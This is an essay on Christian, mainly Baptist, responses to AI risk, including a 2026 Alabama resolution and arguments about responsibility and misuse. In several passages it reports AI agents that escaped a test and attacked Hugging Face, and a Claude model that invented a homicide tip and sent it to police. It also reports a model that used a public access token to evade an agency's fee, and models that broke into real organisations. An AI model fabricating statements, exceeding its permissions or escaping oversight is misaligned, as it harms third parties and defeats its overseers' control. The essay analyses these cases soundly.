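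Watts is right that superintelligence is not inevitable, but the people giving the warning agree with him. Amodei would have no reason to ask for a slowdown, or the MPs for a ban, if they thought nothing could change the outcome. Their warning doesn't depend on materialism either, since the definition of superintelligence that religious leaders used in Rome in 2025 concerns only what a system can do. Even if loving God requires a soul, proving theorems may not. In the week that Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the model has a soul.

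He next makes an engineering argument that superintelligence could completely replace humanity only by means of robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia. People did live without it, but only about a billion were alive in 1800. More than eight billion are alive now, and many depend on electric pumps for their water. Cutting the power everywhere would be one of the worst disasters in history, even if it stopped the machines.

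It might also be hard to know which computers to cut off. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, describes agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Machines would need robots to replace humanity and run the world, but a deadly disease could spread without robots.

Watts then supposes that superintelligent robots do appear, having learned humanity's know-how and "selfishness" from the internet. He thinks they would probably split into factions and engage in something like mutually assured destruction. He seems to mean that they would be too busy fighting one another to replace us. But their fighting could still harm people, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together.

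Watts is the most sceptical of these scientists, but he also gives the clearest account of how AI could go wrong without a wicked user. In making his argument, he accepts that a machine could pick up a destructive aim from its training without anyone intending it, which is known as misalignment. He traces this to human sin, much as the 2019 signers blamed human makers for bias in AI.

### The Tower of Babel

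David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister who works on AI ethics, both answered with the story of the Tower of Babel in Genesis 11. In the story, people set out to build a city and a tower that reaches the heavens, and God confuses their language and scatters them across the earth. Wilkinson said that ever since Babel people have used technology to seek fame, fortune and "security outside God". Jackson saw a "comparable human overreach" in AI, but also found hope in the story as a reminder of God's continuing plans for humanity.

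Their caution is theological, though Wilkinson also distrusts the hype he hears from companies that promise utopia and from media and politicians who fear Armageddon. He thinks people need to "tread carefully". That is sensible, but the truth is not always halfway between two exaggerations, so someone still needs to measure the risk.

The story of Babel helps to explain why companies race to build something that frightens them. It is less help in understanding the machine itself, because the tower never did anything its builders had not planned. Nothing in the story corresponds to an agent that leaves its test and attacks a stranger. A Christian also cannot use the story to argue that human technology will never amount to much, because in Genesis God says that nothing the builders propose will now be impossible for them.

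Jackson doesn't promise that God will stop AI developers the way he stopped the builders of Babel. In Genesis, God's plan continues with the call of Abraham in the next chapter, but the builders lose their city.

### Russell Moore's path from 2019 to 2026

The day after the British answers appeared, Christianity Today published a column by Russell Moore, who helped launch the 2019 statement as president of the ERLC. He is now the magazine's editor-at-large and a columnist, according to The Buechner Review. In 2019 he said that machines replicating consciousness did not worry him. His columns since then have become steadily more anxious, but for most of that time he worried about human beings rather than machines escaping control.

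The first of these columns appeared in May 2024, when OpenAI had just shown a chatbot that laughed and sang. Moore (2024), in *A New Era of AI Is Here, and the Church Is Not Ready*, was "almost persuaded" that AI belonged in the same category as the quill Paul used for his letters, because people design AI programs and God's word has power in any format. But this did not seem like "the whole story" to him because of the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. He wondered whether this unease was just unfamiliarity or a kind of wisdom.

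The same column contains a better reason to doubt the comparison between AI and Paul's quill. Catholic Answers, a group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, had made a chatbot called Father Justin to answer questions about doctrine. The chatbot claimed to be a real priest who could hear confessions, and it gave unorthodox answers, including one about baptizing a baby with Gatorade in an emergency. Catholic Answers responded by demoting it to a lay theologian. Moore treated the episode partly as a joke and partly as a sign of how hard it will be to keep AI orthodox, but it also shows that a chatbot can make false claims about itself, which a quill cannot do.

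In *Moore to the Point 02-05-2025*, Moore (2025) turned to the beliefs of the people who build AI and criticized a "mechanistic view" of society and of the human person. Asked whether God exists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had answered, "Not yet." This reminded Moore of Genesis 3, where the serpent tells Eve that she can be like God. In September 2025 he wrote in Christianity Today that the church was unready for AI mainly because Christians don't sufficiently understand what a human being is, and he was less concerned with how well they understood chatbots.

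By February 2026 he was writing about work. TaxProf Blog's *AI and Faith* (2026) reprints much of a column in which he predicted that people would soon stop choosing one career for life. He placed himself among "those of us in the middle", between AI "doomers" and "boosters", and said again that he was alarmed that churches seemed unwilling or unable to prepare.

In May, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal teaching letter, about AI. Moore (2026), in *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*, praised it as "a protest this Protestant can gladly join". He agreed with the pope that the greater danger was people becoming more like machines, rather than AI becoming too human. Like Wilkinson and Jackson, he turned to Babel, but he thinks the story is more about panic than arrogance, because the builders were afraid of being scattered as well as wanting to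 make a name for themselves. This reading fits the companies in September rather well, since they feared both what they were building and falling behind.

In the May column, Moore expected the AI arms race to far exceed nuclear proliferation because nuclear weapons "cannot design other nuclear weapons". But he also thought that if Congress outlawed AI, the United States would be at the mercy of China and Russia, just as if it had banned only its own nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used a similar argument against the September calls for a slowdown. On this reasoning, even someone who fully believed the warnings would have to seek an agreement with China rather than a ban at home.

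In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, Moore still thought of technology as a set of tools. In a column that TaxProf Blog's *AI, Your Brain, and Faith* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that technology "gives us vast tools" and that Christians should not reject it wholesale. He warned that people who let a machine do their thinking would lose the ability to think, and with it gifts that the rest of the church needs.

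According to the summary line of Moore's (2026) September article, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are "almost beyond human control". The line ends, "Why does no one care?" The headline says only that they "might" be telling the truth, and editors often write headlines and summaries. But the danger described in the summary is that people will lose control of AI, with no mention of misuse.

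This is compatible with Moore's conclusion in May that "Pope Leo is right and the tech bros are wrong", although it looks like a reversal. In May he was writing about what it means to be human, and he found some technology leaders "creepily cold" to anything they could not measure or sell. They can be wrong about that and still be right that their technology is dangerous. The headline is also a useful reply to Merrifield, because it presents the messengers as unattractive but leaves open that their warning is true.

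None of this required Moore to give up a doctrine, but his subject seems to have changed. The timing suggests that the events of the summer contributed.

### The arithmetic of one in ten

On 17 September, the American outlet Baptist News Global published Monte's (2026) opinion piece *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, which takes the numbers more seriously than any of the British answers did. Monte addresses readers who have watched many prophecies of doom fail. She calls their suspicion "a form of stewardship" and asks them to keep it while they consider Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten. She also reminds them of the 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and "then went back to work the next morning".

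Her religious argument is that Christians are "people who count the cost". The phrase recalls Luke 14, where Jesus asks who would start building a tower without first working out whether he could afford to finish it. This tower suits the argument better than Babel does, because the builder in Luke may have good motives and is foolish only because he hasn't checked what the work will require. A developer who releases an agent without finding out what it might do makes the same mistake, even if he is neither proud nor greedy.

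Monte's other example, the shepherd who leaves 99 sheep to look for a lost one, works less well. She comments that "one is not a rounding error". But the shepherd knows he has lost a sheep, and the other 99 are still alive, whereas Hubinger was describing a chance that everyone will die.

Hubinger's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of killing more than eight billion people amounts to over 800 million expected deaths. If his estimate is ten times too high, that still leaves over 80 million, more than most estimates of the deaths in the Second World War. Monte asks readers to set aside for a moment whether the researchers are right. Readers can set that question aside for longer, because the danger would deserve great effort even if the estimate were badly wrong.

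A sceptic can reply that anyone can make a threat look urgent by attaching a large enough number of deaths to it. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, unlike an aircraft's crash rate, which comes from counting flights. The suspicion that Monte praises is useful here, because it could lead her readers to ask what sets Hubinger apart from the failed prophets they remember. They would find that he studies these systems for a living, that his estimate does not obviously benefit his employer, and that agents had already escaped from one company's test. These facts don't prove that the chance is one in ten, but they are better support than most prophets of doom have offered.

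Counting the cost also includes the harm that caution can do, and the same point applies to the Lutherans' precautionary principle. Monte's argument therefore works best for precautions that do little harm compared with what they might prevent, such as having outsiders test an agent before its developer connects it to the internet.

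## The Alabama Baptist resolution of November 2026

Messengers to the Alabama Baptist State Convention met in Trussville on 17 and 18 November 2026 and adopted a resolution titled "On artificial intelligence, human dignity and faithful stewardship". In it, they call AI a tool and say nobody should fear it as a rival to God. They also ask political leaders to make sure that AI does not develop faster than people can understand, test and govern it. This is a much milder request than the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive had called for two months earlier.

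Besides the AI resolution, the messengers adopted three others, which honoured a retiring executive, thanked the meeting's hosts and supported part-time pastors. Nobody proposed another from the floor, and all four passed without changes, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). The vote therefore doesn't show which parts of the AI text mattered most to the messengers. In *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, Yaffee (2026) quotes the text at length for Yellowhammer News, an Alabama outlet. The headline's claim that Alabama Baptists "lay down the law on AI" is an exaggeration, since a convention resolution cannot govern any church.

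### Neither feared nor trusted

The messengers start from the image of God. They write that God gave every person a dignity, worth and moral responsibility that no machine can "possess or confer". By denying that machines can possess these, they repeat the 2019 signers' view that technology has no moral agency. They add that machines cannot confer them either, so a man keeps his full worth even if a program ranks him last for a job.

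They also call AI "a tool to be exercised under the Lordship of Christ". They say it is "not to be feared as a competitor to God's sovereignty", but that people should not trust it to replace God or human wisdom, relationships and responsibility. This is the familiar warning about idols, though the sentence does not use the word. The messengers affirm that people will find meaning, belonging and hope in Jesus Christ, not in any technology.

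The Alabama messengers rule out only the fear that AI might compete with God, which is narrower than the wording in earlier statements. The 2019 signers told Christians not to fear "any technological development", and in 2023 the messengers of the Southern Baptist Convention wanted to avoid both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection". Because the Alabama wording is narrower, it is consistent with the messengers' later request for patience.

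"To be exercised" implies that someone is actively using the tool. That fits a pastor who asks a chatbot for Bible verses better than an agent that works while its owner sleeps. The messengers are describing AI here and telling people how to use it, but they are not asking companies to build only tools, which the religious leaders in Rome did ask for in 2025.

### Systems that decide and act

The messengers defined AI more broadly than the word "tool" would suggest. Their definition covers any machine-based system that produces content, predictions, recommendations, "decisions, or actions that influence the real or virtual world". It includes any such system "by whatever name it may be called", so a company could not exempt its product by calling it an assistant or an agent.

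Much of the resolution's definition of AI resembles the one in a US law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The Alabama definition adds content and actions to the list and does not mention human-defined objectives. It easily covers the agent in the coin experiment, which pursued an objective that no human had defined, whereas a lawyer could dispute whether the federal definition does. The missing phrase affects what the resolution covers, but it is weak evidence of what the drafters had in mind, since they may only have wanted a shorter sentence or may have borrowed the wording from somewhere else.

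The word "actions" matters more because it extends the resolution to autonomous agents. OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, count as AI under this definition because they took actions that influenced the virtual world. A thermostat that learns when to heat a house also counts, so the definition doesn't show that anyone in Trussville was worried about autonomous agents.

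### A request about pace

The messengers urge elected leaders at every level of government to show "transparency, wisdom, and patience", so that AI does not develop too fast for people to "understand, test, and govern these systems". "These systems" presumably means AI as the messengers define it, which includes systems that act as well as systems that write.

The request to slow down would be strange if AI did only what people direct it to do. Nobody asks toolmakers to slow down until carpenters understand the hammer. Societies address the danger of people hitting one another with hammers by outlawing assault, without requiring changes to the hammer.

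Some of the request makes sense as a response to misuse. Governing takes time, and swindlers may get voice-imitating software long before a legislature meets to discuss it. Testing can also help, as when a company checks whether its model would explain how to poison someone. But even that test is necessary only because the makers don't fully know what they have made. "Understand" is the hardest of the three verbs to explain by misuse alone, because a swindler's intentions are already clear, and the messengers are asking for time to find out what the systems do.

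The resolution's title suggests a theological reason for this. A steward looks after someone else's property and has to account for it. In Luke 16, a rich man dismisses his steward for wasting his goods. If people are stewards of creation, as the messengers say, then releasing a machine that nobody has properly examined is poor stewardship even when everyone involved means well. This is a better basis for caution about accidents than a warning against sinful users, because a steward can fail through carelessness or ignorance.

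The request is vague as a policy. The messengers ask for patience, which could mean a two-year pause or a longer committee hearing. They also want their leaders to act "in accord with the developers of these technologies". That is sensible if it means that officials should learn from engineers, who know most about how to test a model, but if it means that developers must agree to any delay, the company in the greatest hurry can block it.

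Messengers to the Alabama Baptist State Convention (2025) were blunter in a resolution on abortion drugs, urging federal authorities to take "immediate action" so that states could enforce their own laws against delivery services. In the request about AI, messengers made clear only that they wanted someone to be careful about speed.

### Jobs, truth and children

The messengers name three purposes for understanding, testing and governing AI: the common good, the preservation of truth and the dignity of human work. The last two concern deception and jobs, and none concerns keeping control of machines, so the messengers may well not have been thinking about autonomous systems at all.

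Reporters read the resolution the same way. The Alabama Baptist summarizes it as a warning about deception, job loss and reliance on chatbots, with a call for oversight, and leaves out the request about the pace of development. Yaffee quotes that request in full but takes the resolution's overall message to be that technology, however advanced, cannot replace faith in Jesus Christ.

The politics of the state point in the same direction. Just before the request about pace, the messengers commend Alabama's governor, attorney general and legislature for protecting "minors and vulnerable people", and urge them to consult Baptist pastors, parents and theologians in this work. The Alabama Baptist's *Alabama lawmakers address AI with several bills* (2026) reports that legislators introduced bills in February to limit how Alabamians interact with AI. According to a headline linked from Yaffee's article,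 the attorney general had opened an investigation into OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned that Americans' "worst fears" about AI were true. The messengers may have shared some of those fears, but they commended him for protecting the vulnerable.

One way to assess this reading is to ask what a person with each possible worry would request. A worry that explains the request well should give some reason both to slow development and to test the systems.

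| Worry | Does slower development help? | Does testing help? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes people's jobs | Yes, because workers have time to retrain | Hardly, because a program that passes its tests can replace more people |
| Liars use AI to deceive | Yes, because lawmakers have time to respond | Partly, because testers can see what the program will agree to fake |
| Chatbots mislead users or harm children | Yes, because problems can surface before the next model arrives | Yes, because testers can look for harmful answers |
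| Agents act against instructions | Yes, because researchers have time to find out why | Yes, because testers can look for disobedience |

Fear of job loss explains the messengers' concern about speed very well but does little to explain their concern about testing. An accountant who loses her job to a program would not feel better knowing that experts had tested it thoroughly. If jobs had been the messengers' only concern, they would more likely have asked employers to adopt AI slowly or the state to pay for retraining.

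Most messengers were probably thinking of something like chatbots that mislead people or harm children. That concern explains both halves of the request and fits the praise for Alabama's officials, but it covers more than misuse. When a chatbot invents a Bible verse or encourages a teenager's despair, the user has usually done nothing wicked and the company did not want that answer. A person who asks for tests because of such cases already believes that AI can do harm nobody intended, and could fairly easily extend that belief to an agent that deletes the wrong files.

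The list of purposes is also less restrictive than it seems. "The common good" can include working hospitals, banks and power stations, all of which a runaway agent could threaten. The grammar also leaves open whether the list applies to testing at all. It may apply only to "govern", since people govern for the common good but test a machine simply to learn what it does.

In the passages that Yaffee quotes, the messengers never mention a system that escapes or disobeys, so the claim that Alabama Baptists asked for a slowdown because they feared losing control of AI goes well beyond the evidence. But concern about human misuse alone doesn't fully explain why they used the words "understand" and "test." A Baptist who wants companies to test their agents before releasing them can fairly cite this resolution, but not as proof that the people who voted for it expect a takeover.

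### Other state conventions

A year earlier, messengers in Huntsville adopted three resolutions, none of them about AI. They covered cooperation among Baptists, abortion drugs and the usual thanks, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Alabama Baptists adopt resolutions on cooperation, protection of unborn children* (2025).

The situation in Missouri was similar. The Missouri Baptist Convention's *Resolutions Report to the Convention* (2025) recommended six resolutions for its October meeting in Branson, and none was about AI. The committee also listed the ten proposals it had received from messengers and a convention commission, including four it turned down, and no title on that list mentions AI. The subject was apparently absent because nobody had raised it, not because the committee had set it aside.

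The closest of the six concerned pornography and social media. The committee wanted parents to monitor their children's devices and the state to require age checks on websites with adult content. It also asked for laws to protect minors from "the harmful presence of social media", treating the product itself as part of the problem. That is close to the view that technology is not neutral, although a social media site that keeps a child scrolling is usually working as its designers intended.

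In Texas, Baptists addressed AI as a means of extending an older harm, pornography. Texas Baptists' *Messengers consider miscellaneous business, resolutions of appreciation* (2025) reports that Jordan Villanueva, a pastor from the town of Blanket, read a resolution on pornography to the Baptist General Convention of Texas in November 2025. The resolution, *On the Pervasive Harm of Pornography in the Digital Age* (2025), notes that the convention had not addressed the subject since 1986 and says that digital technology, including AI, has "fundamentally shifted the capacity and reach" of a predatory industry. National messengers had raised this concern about misuse in Dallas that June.

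Unlike these texts, the Alabama resolution makes AI its main subject and addresses the speed of development and the testing of systems that act. Its concern with speed goes beyond the 2023 national resolution's call for "utmost care," since a developer can take such care and still move faster than anyone outside the company can follow. Three states are too few to show a trend among Baptists, and a single committee with a strong interest in AI could account for the difference. The events of the summer and the warnings of September may also have played a part, though the quoted passages do not mention them.

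Missouri Baptists wrote an AI policy for their convention's staff in January 2026. The Missouri Baptist Convention (2026) tells employees that AI differs from other productivity tools in its possible legal, moral, theological and practical implications, and warns that "improper use" may introduce inaccuracies, bias, data exposure or a loss of trust. Blaming improper use is fair for leaked data but not for inaccuracies, because an employee who follows every rule can still receive a false answer. An office policy can require employees to check the answers they get, but only the developer can change the system that produces them.

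## Whether denying machines moral agency reduces every risk to misuse

When Missouri Baptists blamed inaccurate answers on "improper use", they moved from the belief that people are responsible for what AI does to the belief that somebody must have used it badly. Readers can easily take the same step from other Protestant texts, although hardly any of the writers state it outright. In full, the argument is:

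1. Only moral agents can be responsible for harm.
2. Machines are not moral agents.
3. So no machine is responsible for any harm.
4. Somebody is responsible for every harm that AI causes.
5. So people are responsible for every harm that AI causes.
6. So every harm that AI causes is misuse.

Most Protestants who write about AI would accept that machines are never responsible for harm. The claim that somebody always is responsible is easier to overlook, and it isn't obvious. Nobody is to blame when lightning kills a hiker, and some philosophers think AI can cause harms like that. But even if people are responsible for every harm AI causes, it doesn't follow that every harm is misuse.

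### Responsibility without a bad purpose

Misuse requires a bad purpose, but people are often responsible for harm they never wanted. A landlord who neglects a boiler doesn't want to poison his tenants, but if carbon monoxide kills one of them, a court may find him negligent, meaning he failed to take the care a reasonable person would take. Some dangerous activities carry strict liability, so a company that stores explosives may have to pay for blast damage even if it took every reasonable precaution.

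The Bible contains similar distinctions. Deuteronomy 22 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so that he does not bring the guilt of blood on the house if somebody falls off. In Deuteronomy 19, a man is cutting wood when the head of his axe flies off and kills his neighbour. He may flee to a city of refuge and live, because he had no hatred for the dead man. The axe is a tool, but the man did not misuse it. So even a Christian who thinks AI is as passive as an axe has no reason to call every AI accident misuse.

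A defender of the argument could broaden "misuse" to include carelessness, but then nearly every AI harm would count as misuse only because the word's meaning had changed. The word would cover both a fraudster who imitates a voice and a hospital that buys a faulty program for reading X-rays, even though a law that deterred the fraudster would not protect the hospital's patients.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

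On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented account of a sighting in a real murder case, though nobody had asked it to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the case. Anthropic had given the model the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The company had forbidden it to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give personal data or submit "anything destructive", but had not told it to avoid forms.

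One of the random pages described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips, but it contained no description of the killer. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street that appeared on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

A spam filter caught the resulting email, so detectives never saw it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, ended the test that day and told the police on 7 October. The department had unknowingly held a false statement in its records for 81 days. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police demand that technology companies take "all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems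 from doing this.

The evangelical principle that people are answerable for their machines correctly places responsibility for the tip on people at Anthropic. They sent a model to websites they had not looked at, under rules that had a gap, and went ten weeks without reading the record of what it did. They then took nine days to tell the police because, Anthropic says, it was completing a technical review. The police held Anthropic responsible, and the company turned off live internet access for all its internal tests.

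But the tip is a poor example of misuse because nobody involved had a bad purpose. Pennsylvania's law against false reports to the police applies to people who know they are giving false information, and on 18 July no human knew this tip existed. The test was probably careless, which explains why the model was able to submit a police form but not why it invented a sighting. It could have written that this was a test, or chosen another task on the page, such as summarizing the case.

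Misalignment describes this case better than misuse does. Anthropic wanted harmless example tasks, but the model pursued something like a plausibly completed form, which on this page meant lying about a murder.

Even this description may not fit. Anthropic wrote that the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it added that further analysis might change its view. If that is right, the model may have failed to recognize that the form was real, which would be ordinary unreliability, like a trainee filling in a live order form that he takes for a practice sheet. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, but no restriction blocked the police form.

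Another incident in the same report is a clearer case of misalignment. While helping a researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search a database without anyone paying the agency's fee. The researcher wanted the data, but presumably didn't want to evade a government charge to get it.

As Anthropic uses the word, a model can be "misaligned" even while it is working on its assigned task. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic described cases in which Claude had attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests. It called the actions "misaligned" although the models were trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given. Similarly, an employee who is told to raise sales and does it by lying to customers is still doing the assigned task.

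Novaknown argues that Anthropic's explanation is about what the model meant to do and doesn't change what the police received. That is right about the harm, but the explanation still matters to engineers. A model that can't tell a test from the real world probably needs different training from one that lies to finish a job. Neither fault would disappear if everyone at Anthropic had purer motives.

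### Goals without a mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how to talk about what a thing "pursues" without first deciding whether it has a mind, though some Christians will suspect that anyone who talks this way about a model has already granted it one. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, a person applies the laws of physics, as with a falling rock. From the design stance, the person assumes the thing will work as its maker planned, so an alarm clock set for six will ring at six. From the intentional stance, the person treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

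A chess program shows why the intentional stance is useful. Its opponent can't follow the electrons in its circuits, and probably couldn't follow its code, but can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen. The same approach helps with a system like Claude, whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that training has adjusted and that no engineer can read directly to see how the system works. An engineer might have predicted the Philadelphia tip by asking what a system bent on completing tasks would do with a tip form, but would not have predicted it by asking only what the designers intended.

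Dennett went further and held that a system really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. Christians who think belief requires a soul will disagree, but they can use the strategy without accepting his theory. *Image and Artifact*, the confession drafted by an evangelical blogger, denies that a machine that imitates thinking is thinking. In support, it cites John Searle's example of a man who follows rules for arranging symbols and so gives fitting answers in a language he doesn't know. If his answers were payment orders and a bank carried them out, they could empty an account even though he understood none of them.

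Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), defining agency without requiring a mind. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so, as a program does when it learns. Whether a system qualifies depends partly on how much detail the observer considers, since a program that surprises its users may look mechanical to someone who can see all its rules.

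Floridi and Sanders then call such a thing a *moral* agent if its actions can cause good or evil. They separate being the source of a harm from being morally responsible for it. Their example is a search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives although it is only playing a game. Nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible. When an artificial agent does harm, people can modify, disconnect or delete it without pretending it is guilty.

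Most of the apparent conflict between this view and the 2019 evangelical statement comes from different definitions of "moral agent". The signers require a moral agent to be answerable for what it does, while Floridi and Sanders do not. The choice of words still has consequences. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2006 that computer systems belong to the moral world but are not moral agents, because their behaviour remains tied to the intentions of the people who design and use them. She feared that calling them moral agents would draw attention away from those people. Her conclusion is close to the evangelical one, though she did not appeal to the image of God.

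AI companies already distinguish what a model does from what its user intends. In a report on whether its models might cause a catastrophe, Anthropic (2025) covered threats "caused largely by model actions" and excluded those in which people intend the harm. A Baptist could make the same distinction without granting the models moral standing.

### The responsibility gap

Some critics deny that somebody is responsible for every AI harm. Andreas Matthias named their objection in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the ordinary principle that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can foresee everything it will do, and the machine itself can't be responsible. Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible for some harms, and that society must either do without such machines or accept a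 gap that older ideas of responsibility can't fill.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, without orders from anyone. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame programmers who had warned that the weapon might choose badly, or an officer who had no control over its choice. Punishing the weapon would be meaningless because it can't suffer. He believed that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons at all would be wrong.

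The evangelical writers deny that there is a gap in responsibility. The signers of the 2019 statement hold humans fully responsible for anything an AI weapon does. *Image and Artifact* says that machines "cannot sin or obey, merit or bear guilt", and places responsibility on those who "design, deploy, and direct" them. These writers want to prevent people from shifting their guilt onto machines, which can't bear it, because the guilt would then seem to vanish. They also believe that God sees what courts miss. But a judge who misses no real guilt might still find that nobody was guilty of some harms. In Deuteronomy, a man whose axe head flies off and kills someone does not deserve to die.

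*Image and Artifact* also leaves a small gap in responsibility. It holds people to account for consequences they "foresee or ought to foresee", but Matthias was writing about consequences that nobody could have foreseen. In support, it cites Luke 12:48, in which a servant who did not know his master's wishes receives a lighter beating than one who knew and ignored them. Guilt in that parable varies with knowledge, which fits the paper's standard better than the 2019 signers' rule.

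A better answer to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. Nobody at Anthropic could have guessed that the model would write to the police about a murder in Philadelphia, but they could have expected a model browsing random websites with permission to submit forms to eventually submit one it shouldn't. Anyone who releases a system they know is unpredictable has accepted that sort of risk, so the responsibility gap is probably much smaller than Matthias thought.

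The evangelical position is also closer to Sparrow's in practice than it looks. A commander who expects to answer before God for everything an unpredictable weapon does has a strong reason not to use it. Sparrow would also advise against using it, but because nobody could be held responsible for what it does.

### The ox that gores

Exodus 21:28–32 deals with harm from a creature that acts on its own. When an ox gores somebody to death, the people must stone it and may not eat its meat, but the owner is not liable. If the ox was in the habit of goring and the owner had been warned but failed to keep it in, the owner must die too, though he may be able to save his life by paying a ransom. If the victim is a slave, the owner of the ox pays the slave's master thirty shekels of silver.

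Under the law of the goring ox in Exodus 21, an owner can be guilty without misusing the animal. He keeps it for ploughing and does not set it on anyone, but his guilt depends on what he knew about its behaviour and whether he restrained it. An ox is a better comparison for an AI agent than an axe or a hammer, because it moves towards things without anyone steering it.

The law doesn't imply that the ox has sinned, although interpreters have puzzled over the stoning. But in Genesis 9:5 God demands a reckoning for human blood even from animals, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 signers' statement that God will judge only humanity. Whatever the stoning meant, it removed a dangerous animal even when the owner was innocent, and the ban on eating the meat kept him from recovering part of his loss.

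Neither the 2019 signers nor *Image and Artifact* cites this passage, although it would support their claims about responsibility and add what they leave out about behaviour. Rabbis developed it in detail. In the Mishnah, the early collection of Jewish law, an ox counts as forewarned once it has gored on three separate days. Its owner then pays for all the damage it does, whereas the owner of an ox with no such record pays half.

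English and American courts traditionally used a similar rule for domestic animals, holding an owner strictly liable if he knew that his animal was vicious. Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed in *Robots as Animals* (2009) that the law treat semi-autonomous robots much as it treats domesticated animals. Their proposal assumes that a robot can do harm its owner did not direct, and it does not require anyone to decide whether the robot has a mind.

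Under the law in Exodus, what Anthropic knew and when is relevant to the Philadelphia case. On 30 July, twelve days after the tip, the company reported that its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests. The test that had produced the tip continued until 28 September. Novaknown also repeats press reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August. Under that law, the August applications are harder to excuse than the July tip, because by August the company knew that its models had caused trouble on other people's systems.

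Anthropic could answer that the break-ins happened when it had told its models to carry out cyberattacks, and that a farmer whose bull has gored someone has not been warned about his cow. This answer has some force, but the company was already worried enough in July to start reviewing old test transcripts, and it left the scenarios it considered lower-risk until last.

The ox law also has a weakness as a model for AI. An owner who never asks about his ox is less likely to hear that it is dangerous, and a company might similarly prefer not to read its logs. The standard in *Image and Artifact* corrects this because it covers dangers that people "ought to foresee", so avoiding the evidence is no excuse.

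### What the tool claim gets right

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a complaint from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and found that the airline had been negligent. The evangelical view of AI as a tool likewise implies that the airline, not the chatbot, was responsible.

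Making machines legal persons could have the same effect as the airline's excuse. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year. *Image and Artifact* would also oppose the idea, since its sixth article denies that any "convention of law or society" can make a machine a person. An electronic person with no money of its own could not compensate the people it harmed, and its manufacturer might escape liability.

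The temptation to shift blame to machines will grow while the law remains unsettled. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that attacks by OpenAI's agents have led to a lawsuit. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes Anthropic's legal exposure as possibly vast. A simple rule that the machine never takes the blame is valuable while the law is unsettled.

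The tool claim also protects readers against picturing an AI system as a person. Anthropic writes that Claude several times "mistakenly submitted" forms on which it should have stopped, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page". The same words could describe a keen trainee, and a reader who pictures one may forgive the error and forget to ask who wrote the instructions and why the form was live.

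### What it costs

The tool claim causes problems when people treat it as an account of what causes a machine's behaviour. If a tool does nothing on its own, then knowing its instructions is enough to predict what it will do, and there is no reason to test for behaviour that nobody directed. In Philadelphia, the people who wrote the rules thought of five things the model should not do, and it did a sixth. An inquiry into their intentions would have found nothing wrong, and the company discovered the tip only by reading what the model had done.

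Calling AI a "tool" doesn't by itself make testing pointless, since toolmakers test their products too. A company that sells drills checks whether they overheat. But the drill company knows roughly what can go wrong and can list it. Someone testing an AI agent also has to look for actions nobody has thought to list, and check how the agent's behavior changes with what it is told about its situation.

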